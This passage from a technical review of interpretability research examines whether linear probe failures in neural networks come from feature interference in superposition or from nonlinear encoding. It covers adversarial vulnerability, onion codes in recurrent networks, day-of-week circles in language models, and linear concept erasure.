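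Circles also appear where the data contain no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than others. The network still placed the numbers on circles, because it represented the sines and cosines of angles that correspond to them. Each sine and cosine is a feature with its own direction, and plotting one against the other gives the circle. In a second task, a network learned the compass direction of one US city from another. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities, explaining 98 per cent of the variance, and plotting the two coordinates gave a map.

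Two coordinates can describe any shape in a plane, so calling these circles linear would mean little on its own. The researchers therefore tested whether the networks use those coordinates. When they kept only the coordinates and replaced more than 90 per cent of the dimensions with their averages, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent on the map task and from 100 to 94 per cent on the addition task. When they removed only the coordinates, accuracy fell to 22 and 3 per cent respectively.

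A circle in a language model is not in itself a counterexample to linear representation, but a defender has to say what produces it. If correlations between separate features produce the circle, the order of the concepts around it should match how often they occur together, and each concept should have its own readable direction. If the model stores a sine and a cosine, researchers should be able to read both values and change the output by changing them. A circle that fails both tests would count against linearity.

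### Predicting side effects and attacks

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although the correct class stays the same. Such attacks resemble steering with side effects, because a push towards one class also shifts the scores of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a network simple enough that they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each input contains a block of numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. One linear function maps the input to a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a second computes a score for each class from that layer.

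1. The score of class c is w_c · x, where x is the activation vector and w_c is the direction that the network reads for that class.
2. Each input number i writes along its own direction vᵢ. Changing it by an amount δᵢ adds δᵢvᵢ to x.
3. The lead of a wrong class t over the correct class s therefore changes by the sum of δᵢ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s) over all the input numbers.
4. For a change of fixed total size, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s).

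In the trained networks, each input number writes along roughly the direction that the network reads for its class. If all the class directions were perpendicular, the best attack would change only the numbers belonging to s and t. When the directions overlap, the attack can also change the numbers of other classes, depending on how the directions are arranged. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has the direction (0, 1). If class 3 lies along (0.71, 0.71), an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 leaves the numbers of class 3 alone, because the two overlaps cancel. If class 3 lies along (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers them sharply. The layer has two dimensions and three classes in both cases, so the side effects depend on more than the amount of crowding.

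The researchers then searched for attacks with a standard method that follows the gradient of the network's error, and compared the attacks it found with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, against 0 for random directions. Part of this agreement follows from the mathematics, because the gradient in a linear network is a combination of the predicted attacks. Two search methods that don't use gradients give a more independent check. They agreed less well with the predictions, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network.

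The control experiment is more informative than the match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tried. Any change that altered the prediction also altered the right answer. In another control, the researchers kept one class perpendicular to the rest during training, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's numbers.

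They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attacks of a fixed size.

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Width 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Accuracy under attack falls steeply as the layer gets more crowded. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so some unknown part of the drop isn't due to overlap, but a harder task wouldn't explain why attacks follow the predicted pattern. Elhage and colleagues had found a similar trend in their autoencoders, which became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed.

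The geometry also explains when an attack on one network works on another. With uncorrelated inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred. Someone defending a linear representation claim could test this prediction without knowing the full list of features, by checking whether separately trained networks with similar directions show similar side effects.

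The result is less clear for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the predicted and actual effects on the classes not directly involved. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had width 2 but only 0.16 at width 10, so interference shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow.

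Widening the layer did not make the classifiers robust, however. Average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 at width 2 to 0.12 at width 10, yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 58 to 89 per cent, so attacks overturned about 80 per cent of correct answers at width 2 and 85 per cent at width 10. The researchers see the low accuracy under attack at every width as evidence that limited capacity is not the cause. It makes overlap at that layer seem equally unlikely as the main cause. Earlier layers could contain interference that the experiment didn't measure, or the attacks could exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

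Another experiment works in reverse, training networks to resist attacks and then measuring superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that such training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, replicated this with 100 features in 20 dimensions, finding that the trained networks stored fewer features. When Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But the strong features were 30 times as strong, so an attack scaled to the typical input could swamp the weak ones whether or not they interfered with anything. The experiment explains how superposition falls but gives little evidence of how much harm the interference was doing.

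### Familiar features in new combinations

Probes can also fail on new combinations of features that all appeared in training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed an experiment in which a random matrix compresses feature values into a narrower layer, and the task is to tell whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. When feature 1 is active, the other active features all come from one half of the list in training and from the other half in testing. The training inputs without feature 1 draw on the whole list, so every feature appears in training.

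The simplest case has three features, two of them active on each input, and two dimensions. Use the directions from the earlier example, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose that training includes only the pairs 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. The probe b = (1, 0.58) is perpendicular to a₂, and its reading is

b · x = z₁ − z₃

On the first pair, z₃ is 0, so the reading equals z₁. On the second pair, z₁ is 0 and the reading is never positive. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies every training input correctly.

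For the new pair, features 1 and 3, the probe's reading is too low. If z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the probe reads 0.3 and wrongly classifies feature 1 as below 0.5. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misclassifies 37.5 per cent of these inputs. The activation vector (0.6, −0.52) still contains the information, because it lies between a₁ and a₃. A decoder given the three directions and the constraint that at most two features are active can identify the pair and solve for both values.

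For larger problems, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an iterative sparse decoder. It starts with every feature value at zero and repeats two steps a hundred times or more. It first adjusts the values so that the sum of the feature directions, weighted by these values, is closer to the activation vector. It then shrinks all the values towards zero, which removes the small ones. When the decoder was given the true directions, a classifier using its feature values got about 97 per cent of the new combinations right at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features.

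Linear probes did much worse. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and a width of 47, a linear probe got 68 per cent of the new combinations right. Guessing would get half right, because feature 1 is always active in the test and exceeds 0.5 half the time. A sparse decoder that had to learn the directions from data got 88 per cent. Feature 1 is also active more often in the test than in training, which could explain some of the linear probe's errors. But the change in frequency did little harm to the decoder with the true directions, so it matters mainly when the readings are already contaminated.

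These results support the interference defence against the objection that a probe which works on familiar texts but fails on new ones never found the concept's direction. Here the direction exists, but the probe learned to avoid the interference present in training and failed when other features interfered. The defence also predicts that a decoder using the correct directions should succeed on the inputs where the probe fails.

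The hard part was finding the correct directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on the same data and measured how closely each recovered feature tracked a true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 100 features, most autoencoders stayed at 0.45 or below even with 100,000 training examples, while the iterative decoder with learned directions reached 0.98 with 1,000 examples. Running the iterative decoder on the autoencoders' directions barely improved recovery, so the directions were wrong. With thousands of features, the iterative method also failed to learn the correct directions. At 5,000 features, the directions that either method learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones.

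Defenders who count active features with a sparse autoencoder may get the wrong number. In the test with 5,000 features, exactly 10 were active on each input, but one standard type of autoencoder reported about 120 and another about 300. A third type, which always reports a fixed number, was set to about the right number but chose the correct features only 3 per cent of the time. Using 120 instead of 10 in the √(k/d) formula would overstate the expected interference by a factor of about 3.5, enough for a defender to wrongly blame interference for a probe's poor results.

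### From known features to language models

In all the synthetic experiments, a linear map writes the features into the layer, so linear representation holds by construction, the residual r is zero, and no result could have counted against it. Every probe failure must come from interference or from a feature that the layer doesn't store. The experiments show that interference can cause probe failures and what the resulting failures look like. They can't show how often the same failures in a language model come from a nonlinear encoding.

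The erasure anomaly can also occur when the features are known. It appears with the same three directions in the plane if exactly one feature is active on each input and all three are active equally often. Linear erasure of feature 1 deletes the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate is then 0 when feature 1 is present and 0.87 or −0.87 when it is absent, so a nonlinear probe recovers the feature perfectly. The probe succeeds only because the features are mutually exclusive, since erasure leaves no trace of a feature that varies independently of the others.

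In a step towards real models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used two language models and eight text-classification tasks. They compared a linear probe on the raw activations with a probe on the features that each decoding method recovered.

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Iterative decoder, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

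On Gemma the iterative decoder beat the linear probe on six of the eight tasks. The order matches the results on smaller synthetic problems, but on average the decoder removed only about 4 per cent of the probe's errors. If interference had caused most of those errors, a decoder with the right directions should have removed many more. However, the decoder may not have had the right directions, since it used 16,384 of them for Gemma and the method had already failed at 5,000 features in the synthetic experiments. The small margin is therefore only weak evidence against the interference defence on these tasks.

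The tasks also don't test new combinations of concepts, which caused the failures in the synthetic data, because their training and test texts contain the same kinds of combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text, and they leave building one to future work. A simple version could train a probe for French on French texts about everything except food and on English texts about everything including food, then test it on French recipes. Interference from "food" should shift the probe's reading up or down, and a researcher could calculate which beforehand from the overlap between the probe and the "food" direction.

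## Linear probe error in trained networks

In the synthetic networks of the previous section, every feature has a direction by construction. Other trained networks may store a concept as a magnitude or as a position on a curve, which would also cause linear probe errors. Researchers usually distinguish interference from nonlinear encoding by training a nonlinear probe on the same activations and comparing its score with the linear probe's.

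### Why a better nonlinear probe proves little

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) state the usual criterion, that a large performance gap between linear and nonlinear probes indicates a nonlinear representation. They wrote short texts that place 61 objects in six spatial relations, such as a cup above a table, and recorded the activations of a small Llama model. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the relation. The linear probes were nearly perfect and matched the nonlinear ones, so the researchers concluded that the model encodes the relations linearly.

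However, a nonlinear decoder can outperform a linear one even when every feature is linearly represented. The network of Prieto and colleagues writes every word along a fixed direction, yet only a nonlinear decoder could recover 4,073 of the words. The usual criterion would misclassify those words as nonlinearly encoded.

The criterion works better for classifiers than for regressions. By the noise law, 100 other active features of equal strength cause so few errors at width 4,096 that a nonlinear probe can do almost no better than a linear one. If a linear classifier misclassifies 20 per cent of a balanced set of texts and a nonlinear one 2 per cent, interference can explain the gap only if about 1,450 features are active at once or the target feature is weak.

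A strong probe can also learn the task itself. Suppose a layer identifies the current word but doesn't represent its first letter. A large probe with enough examples can learn which words begin with which letter and then predict the letter, even though the network never computed it. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related case of inflated probe results, in which ensembles of decision trees rebuilt a property that the researchers had just removed linearly.

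Researchers commonly test a probe on words that were not in its training data, where memorized labels don't help. They also train an identical probe on the same activations with shuffled labels, a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed. If the second probe scores as well as the first, the first probe's score is not evidence about the network.

### A ladder of decoders

Nadaf (2026) used both precautions in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, he built a function vector, the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Adding this vector to a layer's activations often makes the model perform the task.

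He then tried to read the correct answer from the activations without steering, using three decoders of increasing power:

1. The logit lens applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer and trains nothing.
2. A simple version of the tuned lens first rescales and shifts each number in the activation vector.
3. A two-layer neural network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, learns to predict the answer.

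A decoder succeeded if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10 per cent of the time. The neural network also had to beat its shuffled-label control by at least 5 percentage points.

| Weakest decoder that reads the answer | Combinations of task and model |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Two-layer network | 5 |
| None | 5 |

In ten combinations, steering worked but the logit lens failed, and the two-layer network decoded the answer in five of those. The clearest case was the first-letter task in an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, where both lenses scored 8 per cent, the network scored 91 per cent and its control scored 35 per cent. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly in such cases.

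That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ladder doesn't include a full linear probe trained on the task. The logit lens reads only along the directions the output step uses, and the tuned lens here can rescale coordinates but can't rotate them. If the model writes the first letter along some other direction, both lenses will miss it, but an ordinary linear probe would find it. A defender who blames interference should predict that such a probe beats the lenses, falls short of the two-layer network, and does worst when many other features are active. Nadaf's measurements don't test any of these predictions.

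The shuffled-label control prevented six false positives on one task, naming an object's colour. The two-layer network put the right colour in its top ten guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time in all six models, but it scored 88 to 99 per cent when trained on shuffled labels. There are few colour words, so ten guesses cover most of them whatever the input.

The same ceiling weakens the negative results. When the control scores at least 88 per cent, even a perfect probe can beat it by no more than 12 points. Three of the five combinations that no decoder could read involve the colour task, so they provide little evidence that the models lack the information. In the other two, the probe may have had too little data, with at most about 600 training activations for over 4 million weights in its first layer alone. The model may also compute the answer only when the function vector is present.

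### When both probes fail

If a linear and a nonlinear probe score the same, researchers often take the encoding to be linear. *SwordBench* (2026) compares standard linear classifiers with two nonlinear ones on photographs of faces and images of skin. The nonlinear classifiers scored higher slightly more often, but the difference was not significant in a test paired by concept. This supports the view that most of these concepts are encoded linearly, though such a test could miss a few that are not.

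When linear and nonlinear probes both do badly, researchers tend to conclude that the information is missing. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) tests whether an image model's activations track physical intensity and finds that a linear probe's error rises sharply for the most intense cases. Replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network or a small transformer didn't remove the problem. The researchers infer that the activations themselves resolve these cases poorly. This is plausible, but both kinds of probe can also fail on information that is fully present.

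Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such a case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps its memory in a single activation vector. The team trained these networks to repeat a sequence after it ended, using a million random sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. The smallest network, of width 48, repeated 95 per cent of sequences exactly, and networks of width 128 or more repeated nearly all of them.

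To find out how the memory vector stores a sequence, the researchers edited the vector and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the intended symbols changed. They tested three hypotheses about where the symbols are stored. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

| Hypothesis | Width 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own subspace | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
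| Each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Position sets the size of the symbol's vector | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks use the magnitude code. Each symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the earlier it occurs, the longer its vector. To produce its output, the network reads the largest component, removes it, and moves on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

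An example with two symbols shows why a linear probe can't read it. Symbol b has the direction (1, 0) and c has the direction (0, 1). The first position has size 1 and the second has size 0.1.

| Sequence | Memory vector |
|---|---|
| bb | (1.1, 0) |
| bc | (1, 0.1) |
| cb | (0.1, 1) |
| cc | (0, 1.1) |

The four vectors lie on one line, in the order of the table. Along that line the second symbol alternates between b and c, so no cut-off separates b from c, and the best linear probe gets three of the four right. A decoder that identifies the first symbol and subtracts it reads the second perfectly.

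In the real networks of width 64, a linear probe and an ordinary neural network both failed when they had to predict the whole sequence at once. A probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 98 per cent. The usual criterion would have shown no gap between the first two methods, and therefore no nonlinear encoding.

The interference defence fits this case better than one might expect. Earlier symbols disturb the reading of later ones. The memory vector is also a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position, so replacing one symbol should change the vector by the same amount in every sequence. The edits in the last row of the first table rely on this. The code therefore meets one condition in Olah's definition, that changing one feature should always add the same vector, but it does not meet the other, that a longer vector means more of the same thing. In the example,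 making the second symbol's vector ten times longer moves that symbol to first place.

A defender could also predict that the magnitude code appears only when the layer is crowded, and Csordás and colleagues make a similar point. Representing every combination of symbol and position separately would take about 300 directions in 64 dimensions, while the magnitude code needs 30. The table shows that subspaces for each position do appear once the width reaches 512.

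But crowding doesn't force the network to use the magnitude code. Nine positions with seven dimensions each fit into 63 dimensions without overlap. A linear classifier can then tell 30 symbols apart in seven dimensions, because a unit vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other unit vector. Equally small networks that did not receive their previous output as input learned separate linear subspaces, so the way a network reads its memory matters as well as its width.

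The success of the magnitude edits in the last row isn't enough to establish a magnitude code, since they also work in large networks that have linear subspaces. The evidence that the small networks use a magnitude code is that linear edits fail in them and magnitude edits succeed. When the researchers fixed the parameters that make magnitude depend on position, the success rate at width 64 fell from 87 to 21 per cent. They studied only small recurrent networks and didn't check whether transformers use similar codes.

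### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension in language models. For GPT-2, they grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters and examined the activations that each cluster reconstructs. A cluster was a candidate if no rotation split it into two independent quantities, like latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, like dog breeds. Three clusters, ranked 9th, 15th and 28th of the 1,000, contained circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

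They then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 similar questions about months correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each day's two coordinates on the circle, moved the activation to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about the other day.

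A circular representation produces a particular kind of probe error, for example when a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the day's number from seven days spaced evenly on a perfect circle, with no other feature active.

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

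The probe explains 66 per cent of the variance. Its errors are largest on Monday and Sunday, because the day number jumps from 6 back to 0 between them while the circle continues smoothly. The errors depend only on the day, so they would be the same in every text. A probe that predicts the circle's two coordinates instead makes no error. The missing 34 per cent is therefore due to the choice of target, as the error was with the black and white Othello pieces, and not to interference.

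A defender of one-dimensional features can instead reply that the layer stores seven separate day features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. Correlations in text can produce such an arrangement, as they did for the months in the network of Prieto and colleagues. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday on Mistral's circle and "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday. These positions fit a continuous quantity, but a mixture of two neighbouring day features would produce them too.

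Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle encodes the day. Seven directions in a plane would give much the same result, because the angle also determines which direction is closest. The researchers call the features linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace. Their evidence therefore counts against the claim that every concept has a single direction, but not against linear representation in the mathematical sense.

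### Facts that rarely occur in training

Some relations between concepts are much closer to linear than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one from a country to its capital. For each, they approximated the model's computation with a single linear map plus a constant:

object ≈ W × subject + b

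Here "subject" is the activation for "France" at a middle layer, and "object" is the final activation from which the model predicts "Paris". They calculated W and b by averaging the model's local slope at eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The share of successful edits is the map's causality score, and they treat a relation that scores above 90 per cent as nearly perfectly linear.

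They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data (about 2 trillion tokens for the OLMo models). These counts correlated more strongly with causality (r = 0.82) than the frequency of the subject or object alone (0.66 and 0.59). The average relation passed 90 per cent causality once its pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference.

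Superposition theory leads one to expect this trend, because in the toy networks rare features share dimensions first and the network drops the rarest altogether. A defender would also expect a smaller model to need more exposure, as OLMo-1B did, although Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to establish this. But the same trend would appear if the model had never learned the fact, and most of the data support that explanation. Across 24 relations, accuracy and causality in the final model differ by 11 per cent on average, so the model usually fails where the linear map does.

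The relation between a star and its constellation is the clearer of two exceptions. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but the causality score was only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model therefore has the information, but one linear map doesn't capture how the model retrieves it.

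Interference could explain why a single linear map from stars to constellations fails, if later layers use a nonlinear decoder to filter the interference out. But the model may equally have memorised each star's constellation separately, so that no common map exists. To support the interference explanation, a defender would have to show that the map fails on stars whose activations contain particular other features, which Merullo and colleagues didn't test. Even if no single matrix works for every star, a linear probe for "this star is in Orion" could still succeed.

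### Probes that succeed too easily

The interference defence excuses failed probes, but successful probes also need scrutiny. As described earlier, Kutluozen and colleagues recovered two coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 neurons wide. Each neuron computes a random nonlinear function of the coordinates, and a linear probe can take any weighted sum of these functions. With enough different functions, such a sum can approximate any smooth target, much as a sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth curve.

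Training changed how the network stored the coordinates but not the probe's score. At width 1,024, a linear probe recovered the coordinates perfectly from networks trained with and without a penalty on large weights. In the reverse direction, predicting the activations from the coordinates explained 99 per cent of the variance with the penalty and 78 per cent without it.

Kutluozen and colleagues applied their tests to six image models and found more structure than in a random network, but far less than in a layer whose main directions are the known factors. They warn that a low reverse score doesn't prove disorder, because a factor stored faithfully along a curve also scores low. Superposition can also produce a low score. If a layer stores 1,000 independent features of equal variance along directions of equal length, each explains a thousandth of the activations' variance, even if the representation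 is perfectly linear. For a single concept in a language model, we therefore can't tell from a low reverse score whether the cause is interference or nonlinear encoding.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights lets a linear probe read whether both features in any given pair are present, provided that few features are active at once. Four neurons are enough to illustrate this. Each adds features 1 and 2 with weights of +1 or −1 and replaces a negative total with zero.

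| Neuron's weights | Feature 1 only | Feature 2 only | Both | Probe's weight on the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Probe's reading | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The probe gives a positive weight to neurons that treat the two features alike and a negative weight to the others. Its reading is exactly 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A wide random layer contains many neurons of each of the four types for any pair. Other active features add noise to the reading, and this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the width.

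A linear probe for "French and about food" can succeed on an untrained layer, and in a trained network it can succeed even if no later layer uses the combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains why Samuel Marks could train linear probes in language models for "exactly one of these two features is present", even for arbitrary pairs. This property equals feature 1 plus feature 2 minus twice their combination, so if linear probes can read those three, a linear probe can also read the property.

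Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score does not depend on training. A score above that baseline is evidence that training made the concept readable, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature.

### Label noise and too little data

A probe can also make errors that have nothing to do with how the network represents the concept. The simplest cause is wrong labels. If a share q of the test labels is wrong at random and the probe's true error rate is e, the measured error rate is

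e + q − 2eq

A perfect probe appears to err on 12 per cent of texts if annotators mislabelled 12 per cent of them. The same applies to a nonlinear probe. Researchers can detect the problem by having new annotators check the texts the probe appears to get wrong.

Sometimes the text contains no evidence for its label. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes that auditors use to look for gender and other social biases in language models. The probes perfectly separate pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". In a more realistic collection they describe, about seven sentences in ten mention no gender or other social attribute, and the score drops to 0.70. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.

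Their formula for the best possible score has a simple limit when the marked texts are perfectly separable. If a share α of the texts carries a marker, the probe ranks a pair correctly unless both texts are unmarked, and then it guesses. The score is at most

1 − (1 − α)²/2

which is 0.755 when α is 0.3. No probe can do better, whether linear or nonlinear.

Small samples make weak signals undetectable. By Hai and Li's approximation, an audit of 1,000 texts has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the signal only if at least 16 per cent of the texts carry a marker. This assumes that the two groups lie one standard deviation apart and that the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Below 16 per cent, they argue, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

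Too little training data causes errors that resemble interference. For example, suppose the French probe at width 4,096, with 100 other features active, is the average French activation minus the average English one. With n training texts of each kind, the other features don't quite average out, which adds a random error to the probe. The error's squared length is about 200/n, while the French direction has length 1. The error lengthens the probe without strengthening its signal, so the noise in its readings grows by a factor of √(1 + 200/n).

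| Training texts in each language | Error rate on new texts |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6% |
| 500 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.09% |
| Unlimited | 0.07% |

Most of the 7.6 per cent error comes from the small sample and would disappear with more texts, so it isn't a limit on how well a linear probe can read the layer. A defender could still truthfully say that other features caused the error. A nonlinear probe usually needs even more data, so comparing the two probes on a few hundred examples can hide a real gap between them.

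### Tests that separate the explanations

Interference and nonlinear encoding should cause a probe to fail on different inputs. Errors from interference depend on the other active features and shrink when a decoder accounts for those features, while errors from nonlinear encoding depend on the concept's own value.

| Test | Interference | Nonlinear encoding | Label noise or too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
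| Keep the concept fixed and change which other features are active | Readings shift by the amount that the overlaps predict | No such shift | Label noise: no shift |
| Average the probe's error at each value of the concept | The averages lie close to a straight line | The averages follow a bent pattern, as for the days | Too little data: the pattern changes with each new training sample |
| Compare the effect of another feature when the concept is present and when it is absent | The same shift in both cases | The effect can differ or reverse | No consistent effect |
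| Estimate the other active features and subtract them | The error shrinks | The error usually stays | Label noise: the error stays |
| Lengthen the concept's vector | The concept gets stronger | The vector may come to mean something else | No information |
| Train the probe on much more data | The error falls only to the level that the noise law predicts | The error stays high | Too little data: the error falls |
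| Correct the labels | No change | No change | Label noise: the error falls |

In the second test, interference can make the average errors nonzero. With noisy inputs, a regression probe shrinks its predictions towards the overall average, so it overestimates low values and underestimates high ones in proportion to their distance from that average. Plotted against the true values, the average errors then form a straight line. For the days of the week, the average errors from Monday to Sunday are 2, −0.2, −0.8, 0, 0.8, 0.2 and −2, which no straight line fits. Interfering features that accompany particular values, such as "weekend" on Saturday and Sunday, can also bend the line, so researchers should balance the texts for them or include them in the prediction.

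The third test relies on interference being additive. If "food" raises a French probe's reading by 0.1, it does so in English texts as well. The Othello probes for black and white pieces failed differently. The direction that meant "black" on one move meant "white" on the next, so the change of turn reversed the reading instead of adding to it. A researcher who noticed only that the errors depended on another feature could have mistaken this for interference.

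No single test is decisive. The magnitude code passes the subtraction test, because removing the earlier symbols reveals the later ones, and it can be detected only by lengthening a vector. A failed subtraction test is also ambiguous when the directions come from a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder may have learned the wrong directions.

Correcting the labels and adding training data are the easiest tests and need no assumptions about features, so it makes sense to run them first. Averaging any remaining error at each value of the concept needs only the probe's predictions and the labels. Only the tests that change or subtract other features require a list of feature directions.

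## Concept information that survives linear erasure

Linear erasure sharpens the comparison between linear and nonlinear probes because it removes all the information about a concept that a linear probe could use. If a nonlinear probe can still detect the concept, critics of linearity infer that the network also stores it nonlinearly, while defenders attribute the result to other features packed into the same space.

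### Erasing one classifier at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the part of every activation vector that lies along the classifier's weights, and repeats with a new classifier until none does better than chance. The paper tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using 7,500 words that lean towards "he" and 7,500 that lean towards "she". Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent.

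Ravfogel and colleagues labelled each word by its position along the "he" minus "she" direction, so the concept was linear by definition. The 85 per cent result therefore doesn't show that GloVe stores gender nonlinearly. The network must have relied on other properties of the words that vary with gender.

INLP can need many rounds even when the concept has only one direction. In the earlier example, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe b₁ = (1, −0.75) reads feature 1 without interference. Deleting b₁ turns a₁ into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times a₂. Feature 1 now lies along feature 2's direction, where a new classifier can detect it. Another round deletes a₂ and removes what remains of both features.

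It is better to delete the difference between the average activation vectors of texts with and without the concept. If the two features are independent, that difference is a₁.

| Method | Feature 1 afterwards | Feature 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 60% of its length, along a₂ | Unchanged |
| INLP, two rounds | Gone | Gone |
| Delete the difference of averages | Gone | 80% of its length |
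| LEACE | Gone | Unchanged |

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the difference-of-averages method with the 35 rounds of INLP on the gender task. The difference-of-averages method used one projection, protected against linear classifiers about as well, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

### What LEACE guarantees

For a concept with two values, the LEACE formula simplifies to

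r(x) = x − [s · (x − μ)] u

Here μ is the average activation vector, u is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, and s is the best linear probe for the concept, scaled so that s · u = 1. This gives s = Σ⁻¹u / (u · Σ⁻¹u), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE uses the probe to measure the concept in an activation, then subtracts that multiple of u. In the example, u is a₁ and s is b₁, so LEACE removes only feature 1's contribution.

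The edit changes the difference between the two averages from u to u − (s · u)u, which is zero. The averages are equal exactly when the concept has zero covariance with every activation, because that covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference, where p is the share of texts with the concept.

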